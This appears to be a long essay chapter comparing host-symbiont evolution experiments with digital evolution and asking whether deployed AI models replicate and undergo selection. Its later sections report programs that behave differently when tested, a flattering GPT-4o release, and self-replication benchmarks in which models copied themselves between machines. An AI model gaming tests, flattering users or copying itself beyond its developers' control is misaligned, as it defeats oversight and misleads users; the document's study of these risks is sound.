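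In *Selection of benevolence in a host-parasite system*, Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) used the gut bacterium *E. coli* and a filamentous phage, a thread-shaped virus that infects bacteria without killing them. An infected cell releases virus particles that can infect other bacteria, and also passes the infection to its daughter cells. Infected cells resist a second infection, so in a culture where every cell carries the phage, the phage can multiply only when its host divides.

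The researchers compared phages that could spread only in this way with phages that could also infect new bacteria. The variants that slowed bacterial growth least took over when there were no new hosts, but more harmful variants did better when there were. Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) found a similar pattern in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*. Phages that spent eight days at a time in dividing hosts became less harmful and released fewer particles than phages that moved to new hosts every day. This is the trade-off built into the earlier toy model of transmission.

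A later experiment with a related phage did not fit the model. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, kept 18 cultures in each of four treatments for 20 days. In three treatments, they moved a small sample of each culture to fresh broth every day and added either no uninfected bacteria or enough to make up 1 per cent or 50 per cent of the cells. In the fourth, they transferred only the phage, so it had to infect new bacteria every day. The model would predict the most harmful phages in this fourth treatment, but after 20 days these phages were no more harmful to the original bacteria than the original phage was.

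Infected bacteria improved most in the cultures with 1 per cent new hosts, the only treatment in which they grew significantly faster than infected bacteria had at the start. This may be because M13 was already a mutualist under these conditions, since infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones from the beginning. If the same viral trait helps both the host and the spread of the phage, some horizontal transmission can favour mutualism. However, Shapiro and colleagues did not identify such a trait, and the bacteria in the treatment with only new hosts could not evolve.

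Phages that had evolved alongside bacteria also became harmful to the original strain. Their own hosts grew well, probably because they had evolved to tolerate the phages. So a symbiont's effect on the hosts it evolved with is a poor guide to its effect on hosts that have not been exposed to it.

Without new hosts, the phage disappeared from 15 of the 18 cultures even though it was beneficial. An infected cell holds only a few copies of the phage's DNA and has no mechanism for dividing them evenly between its daughters, so some daughters get none. Because each transfer diluted the cultures a hundredfold, the bacteria divided about 133 times over the experiment. If 95 per cent of daughter cells kept the phage at each division, and infected cells grew no faster than others, only about one cell in 900 would still have it at the end. Infected cells would need to multiply about 5 per cent faster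 per generation to make up for the loss. Vertical transmission must therefore be very reliable to preserve a partnership. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports that theorists expect strictly vertical transmission to be rare among parasites because of this risk of extinction.

A symbiont can also lose its route to new hosts. Shapiro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, some phages carrying an antibiotic-resistance gene stopped producing particles under vertical transmission. They either shrank through deletions to small pieces of DNA that stayed in the cell or became part of the bacterial chromosome. *Host genotype and environment affect the trade-off between horizontal and vertical transmission* mentions a similar loss in a bacterium that infects the single-celled *Paramecium*. These symbionts moved closer to merging with their hosts, because they could now multiply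 only when their hosts did.

Animals are harder to use, but Sachs and Wilcox (2005) ran a comparable test on the upside-down jellyfish in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*. Algae live inside the jellyfish and feed it sugars from photosynthesis. In one treatment the algae passed from parent to offspring, and in the other they spread between unrelated jellyfish (horizontal transmission). The horizontally transmitted algae became parasites. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left it at a higher rate, while the jellyfish grew and reproduced less. However, the most harmful algae did not do best, so there may be a limit on harm even under horizontal transmission.

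### Sanctions against a partner that does not help

Most jellyfish of this kind pick up their algae from seawater, yet the algae usually benefit them. A grant summary on Grantome for an experiment on this symbiosis gives two rival explanations: partner fidelity, in which the same partners stay together long enough that helping the other also benefits the helper, and partner choice, which in this summary includes sanctions. The jellyfish experiment altered partner fidelity, while Evelyn Toby Kiers and her colleagues tested sanctions in soybeans.

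Soybeans have nitrogen-fixing bacteria in small root swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, which uses energy they could otherwise put into reproduction. In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) simulated cheating by replacing the nitrogen around the roots with argon, which left a normally cooperative strain with almost no nitrogen to fix. They treated whole plants, half of a plant's roots, and individual nodules. The bacteria with and without argon belonged to the same strain, so a genetic difference could not explain the results.

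Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. The plants seemed to limit their reproduction by letting less oxygen into their nodules. With a penalty of this size, a strain that stopped fixing nitrogen would have to more than double its reproduction by other means to outreproduce strains that continued. The experiment did not follow the bacteria for long enough to see whether non-fixing strains would decline. Such a strain might also escape the penalty by sharing a nodule with a strain that fixes nitrogen, if the plant reduces oxygen to the nodule as a whole.

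Hosts can lose the ability to defend themselves against poor partners. *Human selection and the relaxation of legume defences against ineffective rhizobia* (Kiers, Hutchinson and Denison, 2007) compared six soybean varieties from 60 years of breeding. The older varieties produced more seed than the newer ones when the soil contained both good and poor strains of rhizobia, but the varieties differed little when it contained a single strain. Breeders had worked in fertilised soil, where a plant gets nitrogen whether or not its bacteria supply any, so there was little selection to preserve the defence.

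### Making a new union

The best-known laboratory case of a new partnership began by accident in 1966, when the biologist Kwang Jeon found that bacteria had infected his cultures of *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled organism. Each amoeba contained tens of thousands of bacteria, and many amoebae died. Jeon kept the survivors, which gradually recovered and continued to pass the bacteria to both daughter cells when they divided.

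Within a few years the amoebae could not live without the bacteria. In *Development of Cellular Dependence on Infective Organisms* (1972), Jeon tested this by moving nuclei between cells. A nucleus from an infected amoeba usually failed in the body of an uninfected one, but it could survive if he also added the bacteria. Other amoebae that he infected deliberately became dependent in about 200 generations, or 18 months. His group later found that infected amoebae had stopped making one of their own enzymes and relied on the bacterial version.

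Jeon's amoebae could have come to depend on their bacteria without ever benefiting from them. Uninfected amoebae lived perfectly well, so the infection itself created the need for the bacteria. This complicates the comparison by Fisher and colleagues in the previous section, which measured how much hosts suffered when researchers removed their bacteria. By that measure Jeon's bacteria would look indispensable, although the amoebae had gained little or nothing by acquiring them. Judging whether software benefits people by taking it away from them has the same problem.

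In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a union between bacteria and a fungus. They used a hollow needle less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide to inject bacteria into *Rhizopus microsporus*, a fungus that reproduces by spores. *E. coli* multiplied quickly, but the fungus walled off the sections crowded with bacteria and kept growing elsewhere. The researchers found no *E. coli* in the spores, although their method could have detected one colonised spore in a million.

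The bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* did better. It lives naturally in other strains of the same fungus and makes a toxin that protects them against small predators. Giger and colleagues injected it into a strain that normally has no bacteria, and it reached a few of the spores. They used a machine that detects fluorescence to pick out the spores with bacteria, grew new fungi from these, and repeated the process. They put ten lines through seven rounds, then put three of the best lines and a pool of the other seven through three more.

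At the start, 0.01 per cent of spores carried bacteria, and only 6.3 per cent of those germinated, compared with 63 per cent of empty spores. Giger and colleagues multiplied the share of spores carrying bacteria by the share of those that germinated to get a fitness index, which was initially about 0.0006 per cent. After ten rounds the index averaged 14 per cent, more than 20,000 times higher, and colonised spores germinated as well as empty ones.

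To find out which partner had adapted, the researchers injected bacteria from the fittest line into the original fungus, and the original bacteria into the fungus from the fittest line.

| Fungus | Bacteria | Colonised spores that germinated |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | Original | 39% |
| Original | Evolved | 66% |
| Evolved | Original | 88% |
| Evolved | Evolved | 88% |

Most of the adaptation was in the fungus. Giger and colleagues found nine common mutations in the fungus across four lines and none in the bacteria, though their sequencing could have missed large rearrangements. The evolved line's spores also contained fewer bacteria, which probably explains part of the improvement, because spores with fewer bacteria had germinated better in the original pair.

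The table also shows that the original pair germinated at 39 per cent in these three new injections, but at 6.3 per cent in the one that started the experiment. All ten lines descended from that single injected fungus, so a poor start may account for some of the later gain.

The partnership still depended on the sorting machine. When Giger and colleagues stopped selecting colonised spores, the original pairing almost disappeared within one round, while the evolved one lasted four or five rounds. Even in the fittest line, only about 29 per cent of spores carried bacteria, so if colonised and empty spores grew equally well, the colonised share would shrink by more than two thirds each round. The bacteria made their toxin in the new host, but it gave the fungus no advantage in the laboratory, where there were no predators.

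The same bacterium seems far better established in its natural hosts, which Giger and colleagues describe as unable to form spores without it. But *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts* (2026) reports an exception. A host that appears wholly dependent on its partner in one environment may therefore manage without it in another.

### Groups that reproduce through their cheats

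The bacterial mats in Rainey's pond, the earlier example of ecological scaffolding, have a laboratory counterpart. In a glass tube of broth, mutants of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* make a glue that holds a mat together at the surface. Other mutants then arise that make no glue but still benefit from being at the surface. As they multiply, the mat weakens and sinks.

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) had such cheats help the group reproduce, whereas in the theory so far a group has to suppress them. A cell that makes no glue can leave the mat, and if its descendants mutate back to making glue, they can found a new mat. The cheats can therefore act as a germ line, the cells through which a body reproduces.

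Each cycle began with one glue-making cell, which had six days to grow into a mat. If the mat was intact and had produced cells that made no glue, the researchers moved those cells to fresh broth for three days. They then looked for new glue-making mutants and used one to start the next mat. In a preliminary run, all 120 lines had died out by the sixth cycle, mostly because the mats had not produced cells without glue in time.

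In the main experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight and ran them for ten cycles. When a line failed, a copy of a surviving line from the same population replaced it, so the lines competed. About five of the eight lines in each population were replaced every cycle. A control experiment was identical except that the researchers removed the cheats and started each new mat from glue-making cells.

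When cheats served as the germ line, the evolved lines left more daughter mats than their ancestors, but their mats contained fewer cells. The rise in group fitness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), while the fall in cell fitness was clearer (p = 0.003). In the control, both groups and cells became fitter, so the change in the cells was enough to explain the change in the groups. Hammerschmidt and colleagues concluded that group fitness had become decoupled from cell fitness only when cheats served as the germ line, and that selection had begun to act on the group.

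Bourrat's objection to decoupled fitness applies because the researchers counted cells at the end of the mat's six days but counted daughter mats after the full nine-day cycle. The result still shows that selection among groups can favour a trait that reduces the number of cells in a mat, in this case the ability to switch reliably between the two forms. This ability increased when cheats founded the mats and decreased in the control.

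In one line, the researchers traced the switch to a mutation that had damaged the cell's system for repairing copying errors. Errors then became common in a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls glue production. An extra letter in that run turned glue production off, and losing it turned production on again. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues restored the repair system, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. The new switch had spread to all eight places in its population, but it arose in only one of the 15 populations.

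In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (2025), Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues continued with this most successful line for ten more cycles and varied how long the mats had to last. Lines with a working switch kept their fitness, while a control without it did worse. In one treatment that began without the switch, a new one evolved through a mutation in a different repair gene. This kind of switch can therefore evolve more than once, though both times it appeared in descendants of the same ancestor and under conditions that strongly favoured it.

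These mats are fraternal groups, but the two-strain communities in the experiment Rainey describes come closer to a union of different partners. Every two days, 30 of the 60 communities each founded two new ones from samples of about 100 cells, and the other 30 died. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing strain had taken over if the researchers chose the 30 parent communities at random, but not if they chose those closest to an equal mixture. However, both strains were *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and they had not yet evolved a way to keep the mixture stable without the researchers' help.

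### What carries over to digital partners

A software company could imitate the phage experiments by ending downloads and giving copies of a program only to its users' children. The results with phages and jellyfish suggest that less harmful versions would then do better, but only if harm to users reduced the number of children they had. A harmful symbiont leaves bacteria and jellyfish with fewer offspring, but a program could waste its users' money or make them miserable without affecting their family size. Vertical transmission would not select against such a program.

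Inheritance could be more reliable for programs than for phages, because parents can ensure that every child gets a copy. Families might still stop using the program, much as a colonised fungus can produce an empty spore. Giger and colleagues discarded every empty spore. The equivalent for people would be allowing only families with the program to have children.

The experiments also ran much faster than human reproduction. Giger and colleagues' ten rounds took a few months, but ten human generations take about 300 years. The M13 experiment covered 133 bacterial divisions, and the same number of human generations would take roughly 4,000 years. In Giger's experiment, the fungus did most of the adapting. A human population could not evolve tolerance to a program nearly that fast, so most of the adjustment would have to come from changes in the program, in what people learn, or in the rules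 they make.

Researchers decided which bacteria met which phages and which mats founded new ones, and Jeon chose to keep the survivors of an accidental infection. The microbes could not foresee the result or change the arrangement, but people can plan a partnership with software and can also undo it. A phage that has lost the genes it needs to infect new hosts is unlikely to regain them, whereas a programmer can restore a program's ability to spread in an afternoon. Rainey adds that evolution and design would remain hard to separate in AI systems, which makes it unclear what counts as reproduction. If a developer rewrites half of a program before passing it on, selection on the old version may have little effect on the new one.

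Sanctions need less adjustment than the other mechanisms because they work without shared offspring and within a single host's lifetime. A person who stops paying for a bad program does roughly what a soybean does when it cuts off a nodule's oxygen. But as the newer soybean varieties suggest, if someone else covers the cost of a poor program, its users have less reason to keep checking whether it works.

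## Experiments with self-copying programs

A population of self-copying programs can go through thousands of generations in minutes, far faster than microbes. Researchers can also record every copy and error, and rerun the experiment exactly. *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021), a review of this work, calls the method digital evolution.

In a typical experiment, a researcher puts programs into a limited area of computer memory and gives each one a share of the processor's time. The programs copy themselves, and copying errors create variants. Once the memory is full, new copies can survive only if others disappear, so variants that copy themselves faster or last longer become more common without the researcher choosing them.

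Such a population meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection even though its environment is artificial. In Tierra and Avida, the two best-known systems, programs compete and cooperate only with other programs, so these systems show how digital replicators affect one another but give only indirect evidence of how digital replicators would affect us.

### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

One of the first successful systems was Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its memory held 60,000 instructions, each a single small step for the processor, such as adding one to a number. Ray wrote a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, claimed a block of free memory of that size and copied itself there, in a little over 800 steps. After about 400,000 steps there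 were some 375 copies, and Tierra began to remove programs, mainly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Tierra also changed one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, or roughly one change in every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor.

Programs could not overwrite each other, but they could run each other's instructions, which made parasitism possible. A program found its own parts by searching memory for short markers. Changing one bit could turn the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying routine. The offspring could still multiply by running the copying routine of a complete program nearby.

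These parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space. When Tierra favoured short programs, the parasites had the advantage as long as hosts were common. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. This cycle could let the two types coexist indefinitely. It corresponds to exploitation in the earlier toy model of dependence.

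Ray's runs went on to produce resistance, new parasites and a form of cooperation, none of which he had designed.

| Length in instructions | Type | How it multiplied |
|---:|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copied itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Ran a host's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copied itself and kept out the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | New parasite | Persisted alongside resistant hosts |
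| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copied itself and made parasites copy it |
| 61 | Social program | Copied itself only next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheat | Took control as it passed between social programs |

Ray tested 15 parasites, each 51 instructions long, against a resistant host, and only one could persist. Hyper-parasites had a more drastic defence. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its share of processor time to copy the hyper-parasite.

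Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Social programs then evolved that were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor but needed a similar neighbour to finish copying themselves. Ray attributed this cooperation to the programs' high relatedness, and Frank's model of grabbing would also predict cooperation among close relatives. The 27-instruction cheats were still able to invade the cooperating population.

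Ray deliberately kept Tierra closed. He ran it on a virtual computer, one simulated in software, partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Programs in Tierra also couldn't obtain more memory than Ray had set aside for them, so their carrying capacity was fixed, unlike that of real digital systems. Tierra can't show whether digital replicators would expand at the expense of anything outside their own memory.

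### Cooperation between unlike programs

The social programs in Tierra cooperated with relatives, but according to *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution*, mutualism between different kinds of program never evolved there. To test whether it was possible, Ray wrote two programs that each had only part of the code needed for copying. Neither could multiply alone, but together they persisted. As with policing in the earlier models, it may be easier to design a lasting partnership than to wait for one to evolve.

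Mutualism has evolved in systems where programs can use each other's waste. The review describes an experiment by Pachepsky and colleagues in which programs digested some resources and released others. Partnerships evolved when each type of program released predictable waste, but not when the researchers made the waste random. More types of program survived with partnerships than without them, and the community coped better with a change in its resources. But the total population was smaller, probably because partners that depended on each other also limited each other's growth.

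Such a partnership can fail when one side stops needing the other. Rocabert and colleagues studied two types of digital organism, one that produced waste toxic to itself and another that fed on that waste. The two coexisted when food arrived in batches, because the waste built up between deliveries and the producer benefited from having it removed. When the system washed the waste away continuously, the producer eventually outcompeted its partner.

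### Parasites and host complexity in Avida

Avida developed out of Tierra and lets researchers run the same experiment many times under controlled conditions. Its programs obtain resources by performing logic functions on numbers. Avida also has parasites, but unlike Tierra's, they did not evolve from free-living programs. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that neither lifestyle can evolve into the other in Avida. Avida experiments therefore provide evidence about how parasites affect their hosts, but not about how readily parasites arise.

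In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues compared 50 host populations that had parasites with 50 that did not. A parasite could infect a host only if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Hosts could escape by switching to a different function. The harder of the nine functions earned nothing extra. The hardest, which checks whether two numbers match bit by bit, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others.

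The parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, so they could still infect hosts that went back to an old one. This prevented hosts from escaping by alternating between two easy functions. To escape, a host usually needed a function that was both new and harder. Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only a single mutant at each step, so parasites no longer benefited from being able to infect earlier kinds of host. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

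In an earlier study without parasites, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest function, but only because programs received more processor time for performing harder functions. Parasites can thus partly replace rewards that a researcher would otherwise have to design. The hosts did not necessarily benefit from the parasites, since the complex functions were useful mainly as protection against a loss that the parasites caused.

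### Sterile parts in digital groups

Cells that give up reproduction are one of the clearest signs of a transition in individuality. *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) studied when they evolve, using 400 groups of up to 25 digital cells, each a self-copying program. Groups competed for space and reproduced faster if their cells performed more functions, but most functions could damage the code of the cell that performed them. A cell could also run an instruction that stopped it and its descendants from founding a new group.

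At a moderate rate of damage, an average of 72 per cent of cells across 30 runs became sterile in this way, and these cells did 99 per cent of the damaging work. A sterile cell performed 64 damaging functions on average, while a cell that could still found a group performed fewer than one. Sterile cells remained rare when the work caused either no damage or extreme damage.

Sterility evolved in two steps. Some cells first took on most of the damaging work while they could still start new groups, and later became sterile. When Goldsby and colleagues removed the benefit of the first step by spreading the damage evenly among the fertile cells, only 6 per cent of cells became sterile.

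A mutant that regained its fertility would have a better chance of founding the next group, but it would pass on damaged code. Each group began with one cell and went through few divisions, so such mutants had little time to spread inside it.

Avida triggered the copying of a group once its cells had collected enough resources, and it also selected the founding cell, so the experiment does not show how groups begin to reproduce. This outside structure served the same purpose as the reeds in Rainey's pond. Like the bacterial mats, the groups consisted of relatives, so this is an example of a fraternal transition.

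### Changing how a digital symbiont spreads

Vostinar and Ofria (2019), in *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation*, used a program called Symbulation to model unlike partners, hosts and symbionts. According to the software's guide, *Symbulation*, each host and symbiont has a number between −1 and 1 that can mutate slightly when the organism reproduces. A positive number is the share of its resources that the organism gives its partner. A negative number makes a host spend resources on defence and a symbiont steal.

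If a host receives 25 units and its number is 0.4, it gives its symbiont 10. If the symbiont's number is 0.5, it gives back 5, which Symbulation multiplies by five to represent the benefits of dividing labour. The host ends up with 40 units and the symbiont with 5. If the host's number is −0.2 and the symbiont's is −0.7, the host spends 5 units on defence and the symbiont steals half of the remaining 20, which leaves 10 for each.

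A symbiont that has saved 50 units can send an offspring to a random host. It can also pass into its own host's offspring, with a probability the researchers set. Raising this probability produced more mutualism if the starting population was varied enough. This result agrees with the phage and jellyfish experiments.

The outcome also depended on how the population started. Populations that began with stealing and defence did not become mutualistic at any rate of vertical transmission, and populations that began as mutualists did not become parasitic. This may be because, under the experiment's rules, a defensive host gives nothing away, so a slightly cooperative symbiont inside it receives nothing and has nothing to return. If real partnerships behave like this, switching a hostile one to vertical transmission may not make it mutualistic. However, parasites in the Proteobacteria often became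 mutualists, which is evidence against such a strong barrier.

Keeping offspring close to their parents favoured cooperation when vertical transmission was rare or very common, but at intermediate rates it reduced cooperation, sometimes enough to produce parasitism. Vostinar and Ofria think this happened because hosts had fewer kinds of symbiont nearby.

Later experiments with Symbulation added several mechanisms from the theory of conflict. Mutualism became less stable when several symbionts could share a host, as one would expect from Frank's model of competition within a group. When hosts and symbionts carried tags that allowed partner choice, hosts could exclude parasites. Schregardus, Wiser and Vostinar varied the mutation rate of symbionts spreading between unrelated hosts. According to the guide, a higher rate can favour mutualism.

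Much of what a real partnership would have to achieve is built into Symbulation. Resources that a symbiont returns to its host are multiplied by five, which makes cooperation very productive, since the symbiont need only return a fifth of what it receives for the host to break even. The genomes are single numbers, far simpler than working programs, although a version released in 2026 can use programs as genomes.

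### Self-copying without a designed ancestor

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began instead with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the combined code and separated the two halves. The code could change its own bytes and copy bytes from one half to the other. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions, and the researchers did not reward any behaviour.

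Self-copying programs appeared and took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced how this happened in one run by giving each of the 8 million starting bytes its own label. Without a replicator, the number of different labels falls slowly to about 3 million. When a replicator appeared, the number dropped suddenly, because most of the memory now held copies of the same few bytes.

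Replicators came mainly from programs altering themselves and each other, and they could appear even without random mutations. They also arose in the instruction sets of two real processors, the Zilog Z80 and the Intel 8080. Ray had avoided real machine languages partly because almost any random change to such code makes it useless. The newer result suggests that very short programs in these languages can evolve anyway.

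However, self-copying did not appear in SUBLEQ, a minimal programming language in which the shortest known replicators are much longer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) cites earlier work by John Koza, who found self-copying programs through random search and then evolved them further. Ordinary software is less likely to produce replicators by chance, because operating systems normally stop unrelated programs from overwriting each other.

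### Copying and useful work

A program that copies itself may do nothing else. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether self-copying and useful work could evolve together. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes into 32 areas and assigned each area a mathematical formula for its programs to calculate. They tested each program on its formula before it could meet a partner. Programs that passed always met one, while those that failed had a 30 per cent chance. Passing did not produce a copy, so a program still needed its own code to copy itself into its partner's memory.

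Copying and calculation both evolved, but at first they competed for space. The earliest replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, so as they spread, the number of formulas that programs could solve fell. Replicators that needed only a few bytes for copying then took over and had room for calculation. The shorter copying code survived mutation better, so this change happened even without the tests, but the tests made it faster.

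Contact between the areas also mattered. When 5 per cent of meetings were with programs from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for harder ones. Programs in completely isolated areas solved only the simplest kind of formula.

Programs solved more of the harder formulas when the computer copied them than when they evolved their own means of copying, because they could use all 32 bytes for calculation and their offspring were always exact copies. People who want capable programs may therefore do better if they keep copying under their own control.

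### When people set the test

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses this approach to evolve coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. It is named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code after proving that the change is an improvement. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the Darwin Godel Machine replaces the proof with a practical test.

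In each round, a fixed procedure chooses parent agents from an archive. Each parent modifies its own code to make a new agent. The procedure adds some of these new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive holds many agents, not just the current best, several lines of development can continue at once. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the result as a growing tree of diverse, high-quality agents.

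The agents write their own variations, so changes are directed rather than blind. But they do not control which agents have offspring, because they cannot edit the procedure that chooses parents and maintains the archive. This resembles cattle breeding more than Tierra. An agent that was good at making extra copies of itself would gain nothing unless the procedure rewarded that ability.

Later systems change different parts of this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine considers an agent's descendants as well as the agent's own work when it guides the search. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents (2026) also makes the self-modification procedure editable. Even so, an agent that can change how it rewrites itself does not necessarily control which agents become parents.

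Another result from Cicala and colleagues shows that setting the test does not fully determine what evolves. In their experiment, programs that took more steps to pass the test were less likely to meet a partner, and many evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test and during meetings. The test put its input, usually a nonzero number, in a storage location that always held zero during a meeting. Some programs stopped early only when the number was not zero, which saved steps in the test without interrupting their copying. Selection favoured any code that responded to this difference, so the programs did not need to understand that they were being tested.

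## Whether deployed AI systems replicate, inherit and undergo selection

Deployed AI systems can form a Darwinian population under Lewontin's conditions if they differ in inherited ways that affect their survival and reproduction, even though nobody deployed them as an evolution experiment. They run on company servers, laptops and phones, whereas programs in Avida evolve only inside the memory that researchers set aside for them.

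People copy AI systems. Developers download model weights from public websites, and companies load the same weights onto many processors to serve their customers. A system doesn't have to copy itself to evolve, as Spiegelman's RNA showed. But whoever does the copying can decide which systems have descendants, so it matters both whether AI systems meet each condition for evolution and who controls that condition.

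### Inheritance and variation in model families

The largest public collection of AI models is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed the 1.86 million models there. Many developers start from somebody else's model, which they may fine-tune (train further on new data) or quantize (store with less precise weights to save memory). Developers often record which model they started from, so the researchers could draw family trees of the models.

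One of these trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models. Five of Granite's 18 direct descendants are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. The tree spans five generations, while some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

A fine-tuned model begins as a copy of its parent's weights, so some inheritance is built into fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels that describe each model, such as its licence, languages and main task, rather than the weights. They calculated how similar two models' labels were from how often each term appeared, giving rare terms more importance. Models from the same family were more alike than models paired at random, and the resemblance weakened as more generations separated them.

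Sibling models on Hugging Face were more alike than parent and child, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If mutation changed a random tenth of the traits in each child, a child would differ from its parent in 10 per cent of traits and from its sibling in about 19 per cent. The siblings resemble each other because developers tend to make the same changes.

Those changes are frequent. The licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and the main task changed in 23 per cent. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed only English. The documentation shrank to about half its length. In about 30 per cent of derived models, it included words showing that software had written it.

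However, labels are a rough substitute for genes. A developer who trains a multilingual model on English text may list only English, although the model can still answer in French. Software that fills in the same template for every model would make siblings look alike even if their weights differed. The study is therefore better evidence that models inherit from their parents than of how their abilities change.

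### Selection among models

A trait can spread through a family of models without any selection. The Price equation separates the two causes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

z is a model's value for some trait, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the difference between a model's z and the average z among its descendants. The first term measures selection and is positive when models with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term measures how the trait changes during copying.

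Suppose that half of 100 models have a permissive licence. If permissive models leave three descendants each, restrictive ones leave one, and licences never change, selection raises the permissive share to 75 per cent in the next generation. The share also reaches 75 per cent without selection if every model leaves two descendants and developers relax the licence on half of the restrictive models' descendants.

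The trends that Laufer and colleagues found belong to the second term, because they compare models with their own descendants. Laufer and colleagues suggest that environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, explain these trends. Such pressures may act mainly on what developers choose to change. For selection to occur, some traits would have to bring a model more descendants. Models do vary in how many descendants they have, since 16 of Granite's 18 children had none, but a model may also attract developers because its maker is famous or it came out early.

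OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, is a more direct example. According to *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an opinion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's safety team flagged a version in April 2025 for flattering users excessively. Test users came back more often, and OpenAI released it. If the return rate influenced that decision, the flattery spread because it kept users. OpenAI withdrew the version within days, so people controlled its spread and removal.

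A model can succeed in the market without its weights leaving descendants. A company with more customers usually runs more copies of its model, but it shuts those copies down when it switches to a successor. If the company trains the successor from new weights, the old weights are not passed on. The successor may still inherit the old model's training data or manner of speaking, in which case those should be counted as the replicators.

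The model with the most copies may not be the one with the most descendants. When Laufer and colleagues collected their data from Hugging Face, the most downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. Downloading a model copies it unchanged, and only modified copies add variation for selection to act on.

### Copying without human help

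If an AI system could copy itself and keep the copies running, its developer would no longer decide which systems have descendants. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides the necessary skills into four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The first five leading models tested succeeded at many tasks but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last.

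The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 families. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but weaker at installing copies and maintaining access. The institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

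These figures describe separate skills. A system with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that a model could pass every component task and still be unable to replicate.

Palisade Research tested autonomous hacking and self-replication from start to finish in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, copied itself along a chain of four machines on three continents. Over about a year, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

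However, Euronews (2026) reports that the 81 and 33 per cent results came from installing Qwen's files. Qwen was the replicator, and Claude acted as the copying machinery, like the enzyme in Spiegelman's experiment. The new copy did not inherit Claude's skill, so repeating the process many times would not select for it.

The test conditions were also easy. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that the researchers had deliberately put weaknesses in the target machines. He expected that even moderate monitoring would make success less likely, and that defenders would notice a program sending 100 gigabytes to every new machine. He knew of no case outside a laboratory in which a language model had spread this way and run on the machines it infected.

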